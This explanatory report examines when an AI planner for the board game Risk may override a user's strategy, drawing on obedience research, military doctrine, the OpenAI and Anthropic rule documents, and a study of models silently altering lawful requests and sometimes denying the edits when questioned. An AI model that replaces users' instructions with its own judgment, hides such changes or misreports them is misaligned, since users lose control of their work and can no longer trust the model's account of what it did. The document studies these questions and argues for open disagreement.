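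How soon the planner starts to disobey depends on how it infers the user's preference. The majority rule uses only the orders, and in this example it is equivalent to a *maximum likelihood* estimate. A planner could also start with a prior, such as an 80% chance that a user prefers attacking because most earlier users did. If this user's first order is to defend, the planner still estimates about a 60% chance that the user prefers attacking, so it overrides the order. If it had assumed that users give the right order 90% of the time, the estimate would have been 31% and it would have obeyed.

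Milli and colleagues show that the maximum likelihood robot is at least as likely to follow a first order as any other robot that infers the person's preferences. Its actions, unlike the ideal robot's, also don't change if it misjudges how often people err. The researchers therefore suggest that the theoretically best method may not be the best one to use.

### When the planner misunderstands the user

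In the example, one choice was always right, and the planner's model included that fact. Now suppose that attacking Black is right on 60% of turns and defending Purple is right on the other 40%, when Grey has massed troops nearby. The user notices the troops and still gives the right order 73% of the time, but the planner's model has no feature for the troops.

About 55% of the orders are now to attack. The planner eventually concludes that this user wants to attack, and it treats every order to defend as a slip. It earns 0.60 per turn, which is 0.13 less than it would have earned by obeying every order. It follows only 55% of the orders, whereas a planner that tracked Grey's troops would learn to follow 73% of them and earn the full 1 per turn.

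In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose preference models were missing features also obeyed less than they should have, and some did worse than a blindly obedient robot. Irrelevant extra features did much less harm. They made the robot more obedient, because it had more ways to explain an order, and it still eventually reached its full advantage over blind obedience. A designer who is unsure what users care about should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

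A planner that considers only the chance of winning is an extreme case of missing features. If it assumes that everyone wants to win, it can explain a request for plan B only as a mistake, however often the user repeats it. The theory doesn't justify overriding the user this way, because the reward in the model is the user's own, including any dislike of battles.

Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders regardless, and checks for each one whether it would have followed that order if it had seen no others. A maximum likelihood robot nearly always should have. If it often would not have, its model can't explain what the person wants, and it should keep obeying. In the simulations, this test improved the performance of robots with missing features without making the others perform worse. But it works only when the robot's model can't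 explain some of the orders. In the example with Grey's troops, the planner can explain any single order as a preference for attacking or for defending, so it would pass the test and then start overriding the user.

They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but for now should err on the side of obedience. The case for obedience is probably stronger for a planner with a written strategy than their model suggests. The advantage of departing from orders comes from seeing many orders from the same person, while a user playing Risk describes a strategy once and may revise it a few times.

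The errors in the model are also random, but real errors are often systematic. A user who overestimates the danger of Red will do so every turn. The planner would then infer that the user dislikes Red, and further orders would never reveal the mistake. The user's written reasons or answer to a question might reveal it, but the robot in the model can't read reasons or ask questions.

### What an officer may do

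Armies face the same question because subordinates can't always reach their commander. The U.S. Army's manual on command, which traces its approach to Moltke, answers it with *disciplined initiative*. Subordinates follow their orders until they find that the orders no longer suit the situation, perhaps because the enemy has done something unforeseen or a better opportunity has appeared. They may then act without new orders, as long as they serve the commander's intent and report the change as soon as they can.

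Under this rule, a planner could enter Red after Grey left it nearly empty. The situation is new, the user's stated reason for the ban no longer applies, and holding another continent helps White win. The rule wouldn't allow a switch from plan B to plan A at the start of the game. Nothing has changed since the user looked at the same map and chose to stay out of Red, so the planner would only be disagreeing with that choice.

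A planner also has less freedom to depart from the strategy than a Prussian officer had. Moltke's officers had to decide on the spot because a message to headquarters took too long, but a Risk planner can usually ask the user between turns. It has more reason to act alone in the middle of an attack phase, or on a long task that the user has left it to finish overnight.

The planner's freedom to depart from the strategy also depends on whether the user's intent includes the method, as it does in a Risk strategy. If avoiding Red is part of the intent, going through Red doesn't serve that intent, unless avoiding Red was clearly a means to another goal the user wrote down, such as keeping Purple safe.

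### Rules for deployed models

Companies that build language models have written rules about this. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address.

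This kind of judgment could easily become an excuse for ignoring users, and the Spec guards against that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage warning that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency and risks paternalism. The model may point out facts or consequences the user has overlooked, but it shouldn't act on a guess about what the user will eventually decide as if the user had already decided it. When it expects the user would regret a request on reflection, or sees an opportunity the user might want, it should check with the user.

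A planner under these rules would tell the Risk user that going through Red seems to win about seven more games in a hundred, and would then play plan B unless the user changed the strategy. It also couldn't get around the ban by having another agent attack Red, because the new Spec prohibits models from evading restrictions through delegation or indirect action.

Users' authority has limits. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. Under the previous version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), models had to obey users and developers except in specific categories that require a refusal or a safer, partial answer, and a weak opening in Risk falls far outside those categories.

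OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec*, published in March 2026, gives the reason for this restraint. The company's goal is to benefit humanity, but it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal on their own. If models chose which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be settling moral questions for everyone who uses them. The same reasoning applies to less weighty matters, such as how to play Risk. A planner that always replaced its users' strategies with the one most likely to win would impose a single idea of a good game on all of them.

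Anthropic's constitution is the corresponding document for its Claude models. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's values, which he describes as rules of action, but the two companies want much the same behaviour on this question. The version of the constitution published in January 2026 compares Claude to a conscientious professional, who points out when a course of action seems mistaken but respects the final decision of the person in charge. If Claude declines part of a task, it shouldn't hand over a weaker result and pretend it did its best.

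Neither document settles the hard cases. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's Spec have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do when the values conflict. A planner faces such a conflict when it can't reach its user and following the user's instructions now means 30 fewer wins in a hundred instead of seven fewer.

### Silent changes, warnings and refusals

A planner that disagrees with a strategy can depart from it silently, state its disagreement and then do as the user decides, or refuse. Suppose the planner can't tell whether the Risk user avoids Red out of a mistaken belief or a real preference. With a mistaken belief, switching to plan A gains the user 0.07. With a preference, suppose that entering Red bothers the user as much as losing 0.20 of the chance of winning, so the switch leaves them 0.13 worse off. The table shows the gain or loss compared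 with following plan B and saying nothing:

| Why the user avoids Red | Switch silently | Warn, then do as the user decides |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken belief | +0.07 | +0.07 |
| Real preference | −0.13 | 0 |

If the two reasons are equally likely, switching silently loses 0.03 on average, while warning the user gains 0.035 minus the loss from the interruption. Switching silently is better than following the strategy without a warning only if the planner assigns a probability above 65% to the user having a mistaken belief. Even at 70%, warning is better than switching silently unless the loss from the interruption is more than 0.039.

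Warning the user assumes that they will respond sensibly. If a poor simulation reports "62%" with no sign of doubt, the user could abandon a good strategy. But a user who sees the number can at least object that Grey always takes revenge, which they can't do if the planner switches strategies without telling them.

Silent changes also stop users from learning which strategies work. If White wins by way of Red, the user may credit the defence of Purple and ask for it again. Users may not notice the changes on their own. The 18 people who tried the Risk planner's three modes gave similar ratings to the mode that ignored their strategy and the mode that worked against it, so they probably couldn't have told why a plan looked wrong.

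Refusal is at least honest, but it leaves the user without a plan. It makes sense when the strategy would harm other people or when no plan can satisfy it. It makes little sense when the strategy's only fault is a lower chance of winning, because the user can still play it by hand and the refusal only delays them.

Some current models do change instructions silently. AlShikh (2026), in *I Know Better Than You*, gave 15 models 145 lawful and clear business requests each, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated. A model could write what the user asked for or keep any suggested changes clearly separate from the draft. The study counted how often it instead weakened or altered the instructions without flagging the change:

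| Model | Requests silently altered |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 29.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 13.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 12.4% |
| All 13 models other than the two Claude models, pooled | 5.8% |

These percentages are out of all 145 requests. Excluding requests without a complete result raises the two Claude rates to 46.3% and 35.8%. The gap between the Claude models and the rest was widest in fields such as law, human resources and healthcare, where a one-sided contract or a harsh policy can hurt someone outside the conversation. In law, the two Claude models altered 70.8% of requests and the others 19.9%. The models may therefore have altered requests to protect third parties. A Risk strategy wouldn't give them that reason, so these rates are a poor guide to how often a planner would drop such a strategy.

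The results do show that a written rule isn't enough to make a model disagree openly. Anthropic's constitution includes such a rule, yet the two Claude models made the most unflagged changes. AlShikh also challenged these models on 65 of the changes over four turns of conversation. In 75.4% of cases the model admitted that it had substituted its own judgment, and in 20.0% it deflected, denied the edit or kept its caveats. So users who ask will usually get an honest answer, but they first have to notice that the draft differs from what they requested.
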